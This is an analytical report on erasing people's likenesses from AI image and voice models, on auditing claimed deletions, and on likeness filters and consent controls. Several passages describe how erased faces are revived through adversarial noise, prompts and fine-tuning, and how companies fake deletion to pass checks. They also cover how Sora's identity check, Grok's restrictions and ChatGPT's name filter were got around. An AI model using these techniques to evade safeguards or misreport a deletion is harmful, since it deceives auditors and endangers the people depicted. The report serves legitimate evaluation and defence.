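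$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

Since $v_t$ is the normal variance, $r_t$ gives the difference in standard deviations. On the untrained network, the energy collapsed far below the expected level. TINA+ therefore penalizes any search whose energy falls too low and starts the search from a slightly noisy version of the picture. The new starting point reduced false recoveries of Taylor Swift from 88% to 60%, and the penalty reduced them to zero. For Van Gogh's style, the two changes together reduced false recoveries from 60% to zero.

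This is a real improvement, but it doesn't settle the question, because the penalty checks only the total energy. Noise with a normal total could still contain information about the face in its pattern. The check is also lenient, since the penalty begins only when the energy is more than 10 standard deviations too low. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), an earlier visual test, measured how likely its recovered noise was and found it plausible. This check is useful, but plausible noise can still carry information about a particular picture.

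The most important comparison, which is missing, would run TINA+ on a trained model with pictures of people who were certainly absent from its training data. Unlike an untrained network, which can't draw anyone, Stable Diffusion has learned from millions of pictures how faces vary, so it might be able to redraw almost any face from suitable noise, including one it wasn't trained on. If TINA+ recovered these people as often as Taylor Swift, her recovery would be little evidence of what the model had stored about her.

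Tests of language models have the same weakness. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined hostile prompts of 100 tokens that seemed to recover forgotten answers to multiple-choice biology questions. They calculated that such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits and that the recovered answers amount to about 1,430, so the prompt could in principle have contained the answers. They then optimized a prompt on a model trained on the test questions. Using that prompt with the ordinary version of the model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

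Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used a different control. They added internal signals from the original image model to the erased one and compared the effect with that of random signals of the same size. After UCE had erased cats, the cat signals brought them back in 76% of pictures and the random signals in none, so disturbance alone does not explain their return. However, Shi and colleagues accept that the erased model may be building the picture from the information they supplied. Most artistic styles and several copyrighted characters hardly returned. They did not test the erasure of real people.

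The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that a model has kept something about a person. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities, which couldn't have taught the model what the erased ones look like. Recognition of the erased people then rose from 14.4% to 95.0%, so the information was almost certainly still in the weights. The experiments didn't include STEREO, so we don't know whether a model keeps such information after erasure with that method.

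### One photograph or a short clip

Anyone running a visual test on the actor needs a picture of the actor, and a person with that picture has much easier ways to make new pictures. GPT-Image-2 can copy a face from one photograph, and Qwen3-TTS can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, both without any training on the person.

Even perfectly removing an actor from a model's weights wouldn't prevent the model from copying the actor's face from a reference image. If the model learned to copy faces from a million people, a version retrained without the actor would learn the same skill from the other 999,999. Removal might make the likeness slightly worse for a celebrity with thousands of training pictures.

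The actor therefore also needs a filter on uploads, or special responses like those Cancino Estrada et al. and Kim et al. trained into their models. The revival experiments didn't test those responses, so it's unclear whether the responses would survive fine-tuning or compression.

### Whether stopping ordinary users is enough

One could object that these tests are unreasonably strict, since few people will search for special noise or optimize a prompt against a model's weights. If typing the actor's name no longer produces the actor's face, most casual misuse may stop, and the actor may care more about that than about what a laboratory can recover.

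This is a good argument for a hosted service, where people use the model only through the company's website. They can't change the weights, round them or choose the starting noise, so the relevant results are those for prompts written without access to the weights. STEREO stopped all such prompts in the celebrity tests, but ESD was less reliable. If a hostile prompt works 12% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 72% chance of producing the face at least once. The company can reduce that risk by limiting repeated attempts and checking finished pictures.

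The company should still repeat its tests after every update, on the compressed version that customers use, because its engineers could bring the actor back by accident. It also has to check uploaded photographs and recordings, since uploading one takes no skill. If it lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, they can undo the erasure without downloading the weights.

The argument fails for open weights. People who download a model routinely compress and fine-tune it for reasons unrelated to the actor, and either step may weaken the erasure. People who want the actor's face don't need to be experts, because one skilled person can restore it and share the altered model or an adapter for others to download. The erasure therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish the result. Many users may also have kept a copy from before the erasure.

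Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer who published a model or the user who fine-tuned it is responsible when the user unintentionally brings back an erased concept. Fine-tuning and compression are ordinary ways of using an open-weight model, so they should count among the "reasonably likely" means in the EDPB's test. A developer who has seen these results would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the actor's return.

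## Whether an outsider can check that a person was removed

The researchers who got models to generate erased faces again had access to the models' weights. The actor probably has only a letter in which the company claims to have removed the 300 licensed portraits from its image model. Whether an outsider can check that claim depends on how much of the company's system they can access.

### Who can see what

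The company can see the weights, the training data and whatever records it kept of the training. The actor has the original portraits and can use the company's website like any other customer. There may also be an auditor, such as a regulator, a court's expert or a firm that both sides trust. The auditor might get access to:

- outputs only, which the actor can already see
- some internal signals, meaning numbers that the model computes on the way from a request to a picture
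- the full weights, which anyone can inspect for the version the company published
- the training records, including the data, the order in which training used them and the settings

In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to check that data was removed from a model, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests of the model's responses from tests of its internal parameters. They warn that a model can pass one test and fail another, so a provider could publish only the favorable result. The auditor should therefore choose the tests, preferably without telling the provider in advance.

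### Guessing from the model's errors

A common check is membership inference. For a diffusion model, an auditor adds noise to one of the person's portraits and measures how well the model predicts that noise. Models tend to make smaller errors on pictures they trained on, so a small error suggests that the portrait was in the training data. If the error grows after the claimed deletion, the portrait's influence may be gone.

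Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this can't convince a judge when the model is a large commercial one. The accuser would have to show that the test rarely gives a false alarm. The false positive rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}[\,T(f,x)\in S\,]$$

where $x$ is the portrait, $D_0$ is the training data without it, and $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$. $T$ is the test score, here the size of the error, and $S$ is the range of scores that the auditor treats as evidence of training. To estimate this rate, someone would have to train many large models without the portrait. An outsider has neither the company's data nor the money.

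Trying the test on other pictures that the model certainly never saw can badly underestimate the test's false positive rate, as Zhang and colleagues show with an invented example. Suppose a model that never trained on the target has a 50% chance of making a small error on it anyway, but always makes large errors on the comparison pictures. The estimated false positive rate is then zero, when the true rate is 50%.

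Fair comparison pictures are also hard to find. Photographs taken after the training ended are certainly absent from the data, but the actor is older in them, so the test may detect only the date. Unpublished shots from the same session are a closer match, but publishing a portrait can change the rest of the training data. If fans cropped the portrait or imitated its pose, a model trained on their pictures may make only small errors on the original, even if the company never used that file.

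Rezaei and Liu had already found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that these tests often flag pictures that merely resemble a training picture. An accused company could demonstrate this in court to discredit the auditor. The actor's case is especially vulnerable to this tactic because portraits from one session look alike and several photographers at a premiere take nearly the same picture.

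A test that finds nothing doesn't prove a deletion, since it may have missed a picture that is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model trained on someone's data: random marks placed in the data beforehand, watermarks, and the extraction of a substantial part of the data from the model. A near-copy of an actor's publicity photo would therefore be strong evidence against the company, but the actor may never find one.

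### Marking the portraits before training

To use a random mark, the actor could randomly choose one of 1,000 faint patterns and add it to the portraits before delivering them. After training, the auditor measures the model's error on a portrait with each of the 1,000 patterns and ranks the patterns from lowest error to highest. If the company never used the marked files, the real pattern is no more likely to come first than any other. Its chance of ranking among the top $k$ of $N$ patterns is then at most $k/N$, so its chance of coming first here is at most 1 in 1,000.

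This works without training another model because the randomness comes from the actor's choice. But the auditor needs to measure the model's errors, which isn't possible through a website that returns only pictures. If the real pattern still ranks first after the claimed deletion, the removal almost certainly failed. If it ranks 400th, the auditor knows only that the mark is no longer detectable.

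Earlier methods for checking deletion asked users to add specially altered pictures with wrong labels. The disappearance of those pictures' effect showed only that the altered pictures were gone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, instead put the mark, which they call a seed, into the user's real pictures:

1. The user mixes a faint private pattern $s$ into each picture $x$, giving $x_s=(1-v)x+vs$, where $v$ controls how visible the pattern is.
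2. The developer trains the model on its normal task and also on reconstructing the pictures it receives, so that it learns details such as the seed.
3. The user trains a small detector to tell pictures with the seed from pictures without it.
4. After asking for deletion, the user submits the seeded pictures again and checks whether the detector still finds the seed in the model's reconstructions.

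The test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and a model that classified faces by gender. The detector found the seed in 95.4% of cases before deletion and 2.1% after the developer retrained the model without the pictures. In a similar test, the membership inference result fell only from 58.4% to 53.9% after deletion. But the detector also misidentified other seeds as the user's about 9% of the time, and the extra task made training take 40% longer.

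The method assumes that the developer trains honestly and might cheat only when someone later asks for deletion. It can't be added to a finished model, and it covers only pictures that the actor supplies, not the fan photographs.

### A provider that changes only its answers

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested how easily a dishonest provider could pass the usual checks. They used ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, on two datasets of small pictures of objects and animals (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100) and one of faces labeled by identity (FaceScrub).

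Researchers have faked two kinds of deletion. To fake the removal of a whole category, such as one person from a face recognition model, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal description of a picture into a label. Given a picture of that person, the model then assigned almost equal probabilities to the possible labels, but its earlier layers stayed the same. To fake the removal of individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and kept a list of those pictures. Whenever someone submitted one, the system returned an answer recorded earlier for a similar picture that the model had never trained on.

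Three existing checks used only the model's outputs. One measured accuracy, one used membership inference, and one compared responses before and after the deletion. On average, they accepted the fake deletion in 97.0% of the category tests and 97.7% of the individual picture tests.

Zhou and colleagues then built a check that looks at representations, the internal numbers from which a model forms its answer. The auditor runs the original and the altered model on the same pictures and measures four things:

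- whether different parts of the network become active
- how far each picture's representation has moved
- whether the pictures closest to it are still the same ones
- whether it still lies near other pictures of its category

The auditor makes the same measurements on pictures that should have stayed in the model, because any update can shift representations a little. The check accepts a deletion only if at least two of the four differences are larger than chance would explain. It rejected 99.5% of fake category removals and 99.8% of fake picture removals, and accepted 98.9% and 94.9% of the genuine ones, respectively.

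The numbers are impressive, but both fakes left the representations unchanged, which is what the check is designed to detect. A provider that knew about the check would try to change the representations too. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would be much harder because the auditor keeps the comparison pictures and the passing score secret.

Incomplete deletion is a more practical worry. In one experiment, researchers removed only three quarters of the pictures requested for deletion, then retrained the model. The check still accepted the result in 84% of the category tests and 65% of the individual picture tests. A company that removed 225 of the actor's 300 portraits might therefore pass.

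Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to future work. The same deception would probably be easy with a generative model, since a filter that blocks the actor's name already looks like removal to anyone who sees only the website. The check would be harder to apply, because a diffusion model computes different internal numbers for every prompt and at every noise level, and the auditor would have to decide which ones to compare. An honest company could also fail the check, since removing only the 300 portraits may hardly change how the model represents the actor's face.

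For language models, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider produce the evidence itself. For each deleted text, it calculates how much less likely the text has become:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\big]$$

The tokens of the text are $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and each probability depends on the preceding tokens. If $G$ is large for deleted texts and near zero for others, the provider can show that it changed the model's behavior on the right data. But evidence that reassures the person who asked for deletion may also let a stranger discover which data someone wanted removed. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested could provide this evidence while also hiding the deletion from strangers, forgetting the data and preserving the model's other abilities.

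When a method leaves too small a gap, their remedy trains the model further to widen it. The original model then drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts with a large gap. This improved the scores, but higher scores are weak evidence of deletion because the provider trains the model to do well on the measure it later reports. The original model also stays in service with everything it learned, so by the actor's standards the provider would be describing blocked outputs as removal.

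### The same weights with or without the actor

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a company can't prove a deletion even by giving an auditor the complete weights, because training can reach the same weights with or without a given example.

Training usually processes examples in small batches and adjusts the weights by the average effect of each batch:

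$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t,x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights before the step, $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\nabla L(w_t,x_i)$ gives the effect of example $x_i$. The examples change the weights only through the average of their effects. If two photographs have effects of 0.5 and −0.1 on some weight, the average is 0.2. Two other photographs with effects of 0.3 and 0.1 would move that weight by the same amount.

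A dishonest company could search its training log for each batch that includes the actor and find a substitute without the actor that has almost the same average effect on the model. It could then present a plausible training history that never mentions the actor and ends with the model's actual weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and report that it works on standard models and datasets. When two batches have nearly the same effect, nobody can tell from the finished weights which one was used.

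"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" argues that a company can prove only that it followed a certain procedure, never that a set of weights is free of someone's data. The paper's further claim that this invalidates all existing approximate methods goes too far, because the definition with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ already compares the outcomes of two procedures, not two particular models. The argument is a serious problem for a company whose only evidence is that its altered weights lie close to those of a retrained model. Forged batches, which imitate a training step without using the person's data, match the original step only approximately, so a log that has to reproduce the weights bit for bit should be much harder to fake.

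An auditor can still use the weights to show that a removal failed. If the auditor extracts a near-copy of a licensed portrait, or fine-tuning on other people brings the actor's face back, there is good reason to reject the company's claim. But no test of the weights could provide equally good reason to accept it.

A regulator should therefore order a specific action, such as retraining a named model without a listed set of files, rather than order that the model "not contain" the actor. It should ask for records made during training, because a company can tailor an account it writes afterwards. Since the GDPR already requires the company to demonstrate compliance, the regulator could count missing records against it. The regulator could then test the weights for evidence that contradicts the records.

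### Proving that a training run took place

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data in it. The company first gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of its data and starting weights, which would no longer match if the company changed either. It then proves that each update followed from them. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to deletion by using a mask to switch off selected examples within the calculation. It also adds defenses against the forging that Thudi and colleagues describe.

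The difficulty is the time it takes to generate a proof. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed was the first such proof of training to work for networks with millions of weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that this proof takes just under a second per update for 10 million weights. Another system needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

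*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by proving how well a finished model scores on a test, not how the company trained it. The company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test, so it can't adjust the model to pass. Proving the main operations of a language model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds. The test can be the model's error on a single item, as in membership inference. A provider then couldn't swap in another picture's answer, as Zhou and colleagues did, because the score has to come from the committed weights. But the auditor would still have to decide what a small error proves.

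Liu and Sharma use a signed log instead. During training, their system records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after every step, and links the records so that a later change to one breaks the chain. It also repeats a random sample of the steps, 1% in their main tests, to see whether they give the recorded result. If the company secretly used the actor's portraits in $k$ steps, the chance of repeating at least one of them is

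$$1-0.99^k$$

That is about 95% if the 300 portraits are spread over 300 steps, but only 1% if the company puts them all in one step.

Liu and Sharma ran this on language models with up to 2.02 billion weights, and it made training at most 19% slower. The largest of these seems to be the largest model anyone had trained from scratch with this kind of evidence by late 2026, and it is more than twice the size of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022. However, they measured the slowdown over only 100 million tokens of text, much less than a commercial model trains on. The fast version of the system also relies on scrambled software that they assume the company can't alter or imitate.

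The auditor needs access to the training data as well as the log to confirm that a picture was absent from training. Even then, the auditor can use fingerprints only to check for particular files, not for the person in them. A cropped copy of a portrait has a different fingerprint from the original, so the company could truthfully show that it used none of the 300 files even though it trained on cropped copies of all of them.

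*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) recommends secure hardware where cryptographic proofs are incomplete or require too much computation. In *PAL\*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues ran training in a protected area of an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to tamper with. The hardware then signs a statement that links fingerprints of the data and settings to a fingerprint of the resulting weights.

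The same system can sign a statement that a particular filter produced the training set, and another that a particular model produced an answer. Together, these statements could connect a dataset without the listed portraits to the model behind the company's website. But the design doesn't protect against physical attacks on the hardware, which matters if the company owns the machines. Renting machines from an independent cloud provider would reduce that risk.

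| Method | What it establishes | Largest model tested | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every update | The company ran the stated training on the committed data | 10 million weights | Just under a second per update |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The finished model gets this score on the auditor's test | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Signed log with spot checks | The training probably followed the log | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% extra |
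| Secure hardware, full training | These data and settings produced these weights | 124 million weights | Up to 5.6% extra |
| Secure hardware, adapter only | These data and settings produced this adapter | 8 billion weights, nearly all unchanged | Up to 1.4% extra |

The billion-weight models in the table all generate text, and none of the tests involved an image or voice generator. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that adapters are the natural place to start, because the large base model stays fixed. But that doesn't help much with the actor's adapter. The actor already knows which photographs went into it and wants to know whether the file is gone, and no proof about training can show that nobody kept a copy.

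### What the actor could ask for

The company is unlikely to hand its weights and training data to one actor, but it could provide a signed statement that names the files it removed, the models it changed and the date. The statement should also specify whether the company retrained each model, altered its weights or only added a filter. Writing it would take little effort, and a vague statement would be a reason to doubt the removal.

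For future models, the actor could ask for log entries showing that training excluded the 300 files. The company should also explain how it searched for copies of those files and for photographs of the actor taken by other people, since the log can't show whether the search was thorough. For the adapter, the best available evidence is probably a record of where the company stored the file, who had access to it and when staff deleted each copy.

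Checking a claim about the existing general model requires an independent auditor bound by confidentiality. The auditor would need the old and new versions of the model, a searchable index of the training data, and permission to fine-tune and compress the new version to see whether the actor's face returns. Few performers could pay for this alone, but a union could negotiate one audit on behalf of many members.

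The actor has the most influence before signing the license. The contract could allow random marks in the portraits and require signed training logs and an audit after the license ends. No such contract covers the web photographs, so the actor would have to rely on a regulator to demand the company's records.

A company that falsely claims to have deleted someone's data takes a legal risk that it could avoid by admitting the limits of what it did. In the United States, the FTC can treat the claim as a deceptive business practice, and Everalbum had to delete its models after breaking a similar promise. In the EU, a regulator would be unlikely to show leniency when fining a company that had misled it about a deletion. If the actor dropped a lawsuit or signed a settlement because of the false claim, the actor might also be able to sue for fraud.

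The company might still expect to avoid being caught, because the fakes by Zhou and colleagues often passed checks based on outputs. A former employee, a leaked training log or a court order to produce records would be a greater risk to it.

An honest company can also make a false claim by accident, for example by missing a cropped copy or forgetting an old version of the model. It would be safer to write "we retrained this model without these 300 files, and our website now blocks your name" than "we have removed you from our AI". The actor would also learn from the first statement that the fan photographs are still in the model.

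## What companies do when a person says no

When a person withdraws permission from a commercial service, the company usually stops new uses of their likeness and deletes the files it made from their recordings. It does not change the general model, and other people keep the videos and recordings they have already made. For about seven months, OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 offered some of the strongest controls of this kind.

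### Sora 2 from launch to closure

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing its videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a general block on generating real people, with an exception for users who recorded their own face and voice to make a "cameo", later renamed a character. These users could choose who could put their cameo in videos. On its launch page, OpenAI said it aimed to give people control of their likeness "end-to-end".

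According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people could revoke access to their character at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts. Few services let someone delete a video that a stranger made. But deleting a video from the app didn't affect copies already downloaded or posted elsewhere. OpenAI's internal tools could trace a video back to Sora, which helps identify a copy but doesn't remove it.

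Revoking a character changed what the service would generate, but OpenAI did not promise to change the model's weights. If a character worked like a reference image, stored separately from the model, the weights may never have contained anything from the recording. But OpenAI lists information provided by users among the sources of Sora 2's training data, so someone who revoked a character couldn't be sure that OpenAI hadn't trained on their uploads.

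9to5Mac reported that people who shared their cameo initially had almost no control over what others did with it, and might see themselves expressing political views opposite to their own. OpenAI soon let them add restrictions, such as "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary". Some users found ways to remove the moving watermark that identified the videos as generated.

Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, said it got past the identity check within 24 hours by impersonating well-known people. Videos with the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice also appeared without his permission. In October 2025, OpenAI, Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA issued a joint statement about stronger safeguards.

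OpenAI required living people to opt in, but it let users generate dead historical figures until someone objected. After users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI agreed to let estates and authorized representatives ask it to stop the use of a likeness. Fortune (2025) noted that it wasn't clear who counted as a historical figure, or whether each family would have to make its own request.

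By March 23, 2026, OpenAI was letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people pictured had agreed. It applied stricter content rules to these videos than to characters. But a person pictured in a friend's upload had no character to revoke, and might never learn about the video.

The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The reason was the cost of computing, not consent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26, 2026 as the end date for the app and September 24 for the API. OpenAI also promised to permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora after any final export period.

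That deletion presumably includes the recordings behind the characters but probably not the weights, which another company may soon use. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks to bring the model back through a start-up. *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, names the founders as the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head Bill Peebles and the investor Sujay Jaswa. Their start-up would adapt Sora and sell it to filmmakers, and OpenAI would receive shares. The two sides hadn't decided whether the start-up would get the weights, but it would have enough access to customize the model heavily.

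Neither company has explained what would happen to people's consent. Someone who let friends use their character in a social app didn't agree to appear in a film studio's software, so the start-up would need new permission to use any recordings that survive. For people in the general training data, the problem is that the restrictions on real people seem to have depended heavily on filters around the model, since OpenAI tested those filters on videos from a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2. If the start-up received the weights, it might have to rebuild the filters. If OpenAI had already deleted its users' data, the start-up might not know who had refused.

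### What voice and avatar companies delete

ElevenLabs runs a marketplace where people share clones of their own voices and can earn money when customers use them. Under its *Voice Library Addendum*, people can withdraw a voice at any time, but the withdrawal takes full effect only after a notice period they chose when they shared it. The voice disappears from the marketplace immediately. Customers who had already added it can keep making new recordings until the notice period ends, and can still use those recordings afterward.

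If an actor shares a voice on ElevenLabs with a two-year notice period and withdraws it on January 1, 2027, existing customers can still use it to read new scripts until January 1, 2029. The actor can't shorten the period. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library* guide lists a range of 30 days to two years, but another help page, *What is a notice period?*, lists a minimum of three months. People who set no notice period can withdraw their voice immediately, but they earn more with a longer one.

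Some notice is reasonable, because a business that has built a telephone service around a voice needs time to replace it. But two years is a long time for someone whose clone is reading scripts they object to. Turning on the filter for prohibited topics doesn't help much, since it applies only to customers who add the voice later. ElevenLabs also offers "Infinity voices", made from licensed recordings, which have an infinite notice period.

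The addendum preserves people's rights under data protection law, so an actor in the EU could try to withdraw consent under the GDPR before the notice period ended. ElevenLabs might answer that it relies on the contract rather than consent. Residents of Illinois can't share their voices, most likely because of the state's biometric privacy law.

These terms help only people who made the clone themselves. Someone whose voice a stranger has cloned from an interview has no account from which to delete the clone. In March 2025, the nonprofit Consumer Reports found that four of six voice cloning products it examined, including ElevenLabs', had no technical means of ensuring that the speaker had agreed.

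Synthesia, a London company, makes talking avatars, often of its customers' employees. *Avatar Policy Foundation*, a guide by Diaz-Gomes, tells customers that people can review how their avatar is used and revoke permission at any time. Diaz-Gomes writes in *What is the time frame to complete a deletion request?* that Synthesia removes all copies of an avatar or voice from its systems within 90 days, then confirms the deletion in writing. Synthesia's *Customer Terms of Service* state that customers can't export avatars, so nobody outside the company should have a working copy after the deletion.

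The finished videos remain, however, and under Synthesia's *User Terms of Service* they belong to the customer, not the person who appears in them. An avatar also stays in the employer's workspace after the person leaves, unless the person or an administrator deletes it. If the person had shared it, colleagues can keep making new videos with it. Someone who has lost access to their work account might write to Synthesia, but its *Data Request Policy* refers individuals who want data removed to the customer, so they may have to ask their former employer, even if they left on bad terms.

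In 2024, *The Guardian* reported that actors who had licensed their faces to Synthesia for stock avatars later appeared in propaganda, including videos praising the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Synthesia could ban the accounts responsible, but it couldn't remove copies already circulating on social media.

HeyGen, an American competitor, distinguishes three uses of a person's face in its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024, updated May 2026). For people in Europe, it deletes within minutes the measurements used to verify their identity. It keeps the data behind an avatar while the avatar is active and deletes them within 60 days of its removal. If someone withdraws permission to use their videos for training, HeyGen deletes identifiable data within 60 days, but only as far as it can without "compromising the integrity of already-trained models".

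HeyGen adds in its notice that data irreversibly absorbed into the weights, in a form nobody can extract, are no longer personal data. This resembles the EDPB's test for an anonymous model, but HeyGen has to show that its model passes, and it gives no measurements in the notice. HeyGen also tells people that they can withdraw consent to training, but in Europe it claims legitimate interest as the legal ground for that training. It could therefore treat a refusal as an objection, for which the person has to give reasons.

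Google avoids most of this difficulty in its own avatar feature. Its *Create, use & manage your avatar* says Google doesn't train its generative models on users' recordings, except to address abuse or harm. Deleting the recordings prevents new videos, but published ones stay up until someone deletes them separately. YouTube stores its own copy of the recordings, which users can easily miss. Google's *Your data and using AI features on YouTube* explains that users have to delete that copy in YouTube.

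| Service | When new use stops | When the company deletes the data | What others keep | What happens to the general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sora (closed) | When the person revoked access | After any final export period | Downloaded videos | No promise |
| ElevenLabs, shared voices | At once, or after up to two years' notice | The owner can delete the voice once the notice ends | Recordings made before the notice ended | No promise in the marketplace terms |
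| Synthesia | When the owner stops sharing or deletes the avatar | Within 90 days | Finished videos | No duty to retrain after the contract ends |
| HeyGen, in Europe | When the person or customer deletes the avatar | Within 60 days | Not covered in the biometric notice | Stays as it is if removal would damage it |
| Google | When the user deletes the recordings | No deadline given | Published videos | Not trained on the recordings, except against abuse |

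### How a service blocks one person

None of these terms prevents a stranger from uploading the actor's photograph or typing the actor's name. To block those requests, a service can make three checks:

1. Before generation, it compares the text with a list of names. A language model can also look for descriptions of a person that avoid the name.
2. If the user uploads a photograph or recording, the service computes an identity embedding and compares it with the embeddings of people on its block list.
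3. After generation, it makes the same comparison with faces and voices in the output.

A face or voice counts as a match when its similarity to a stored embedding exceeds a threshold:

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}\ge\tau$$

Here $a$ comes from the new picture, $b$ from the block list, and $\tau$ is the threshold. A lower threshold catches more pictures of the actor but also more of other people. The third check is harder than the second because generated likenesses are imperfect. In Ren and colleagues' test, repeated editing reduced the likeness to about 0.53, so a threshold of 0.6 on the same scale would miss many of those pictures, even if a friend could still recognize the person.

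Sora had automated checks on prompts, video frames and transcripts of the generated speech. Checking a transcript can catch a forbidden script but can't identify a cloned voice, because a transcript doesn't include the sound. Voice matching is possible, though. ElevenLabs lets customers search its marketplace with an audio clip and shows them the original voice if it is there. Someone who suspects their voice is on sale could use the same tool to look for it.

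Name filters are the simplest check, and ChatGPT's showed their main weakness. In November 2024, users noticed that the chatbot stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly that it had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him.

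OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and restored it. ChatGPT often broke off mid-sentence, so the block was almost certainly a separate filter that stopped text the model could still generate. The filter affected everyone with the same name, so a teacher with a pupil called David Faber couldn't have ChatGPT write out a class list. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that a blocked name in faint letters on a picture could end a conversation, so anyone could use a stranger's erasure request to stop ChatGPT from reading their own material.

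A name filter on an image generator would have the same side effects, and users could get around it by describing the actor or uploading a photograph. The service could ask which David Faber a user means, but a user who wants the blocked one can lie.

A service can apply a broader restriction without recognizing anyone, but it has to do so everywhere. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. On January 9, 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, but people could still make such pictures for free in the separate Grok app.

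On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters then tested it with photographs of themselves and one another, and said in their prompts that the person hadn't agreed. Grok made sexualized pictures in response to 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. If a company can't consistently stop its model from fulfilling prompts that state the lack of consent, its promise to block one actor deserves little trust without an independent test.

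### Error rates at scale

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes on a popular service. OpenAI tested Sora's filters on sexual content that used a person's likeness. The filters caught 98.4% of the forbidden videos and let through 97.6% of the harmless ones. These figures measure how well the filters enforced content rules, not how well they recognized faces, and the test used prompts collected from people trying to break the rules. If a likeness filter had the same error rates, it would miss 16 of every 1,000 forbidden videos and block 24 of every 1,000 harmless ones.

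Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of which would produce pictures of the blocked actor. At those rates, the filter would miss 1.6 of the 100 on an average day, or 584 a year. It would also block 2.4% of the other 999,900 requests, which is almost 24,000 a day. Only about one in 245 blocked requests would have involved the actor. The company would probably loosen the filter to reduce complaints, which would let more pictures of the actor through.

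Face matching makes far fewer false matches per comparison, but the service has to compare each upload with everyone on the list. If $f$ is the chance that two different people match and $N$ is the number of people blocked, the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless upload is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

assuming that the comparisons are independent. The table uses an error rate of one in a million and a million harmless uploads a day.

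| People on the block list | Harmless uploads blocked per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 9,950 |
| 100,000 | about 95,200 |

Blocking a few hundred celebrities is therefore quite manageable, but giving everyone the right to be blocked would be much harder at the same level of accuracy. The service could require a closer match as the list grew, but it would then miss more of the altered and generated faces it was meant to catch.

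The mistakes would affect some groups more than others. In 2019, the American standards agency NIST found that many face recognition programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for White ones, depending on the program. Newer programs are more accurate overall, but a company would still need to measure error rates for each group. Family members who look alike would also have trouble. If one identical twin asked for a block, the other might be unable to make a picture of themselves.

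A company can reduce errors by comparing fewer faces. Meta does this when it looks for fraudulent advertisements that misuse celebrities. Its systems compare the face in an advertisement with the celebrity's profile pictures only after finding signs of a scam. A generator could likewise run its face check only on suspicious requests, such as those for nudity. But this would miss a stranger who uploaded the actor's photograph to make an ordinary-looking advertisement.

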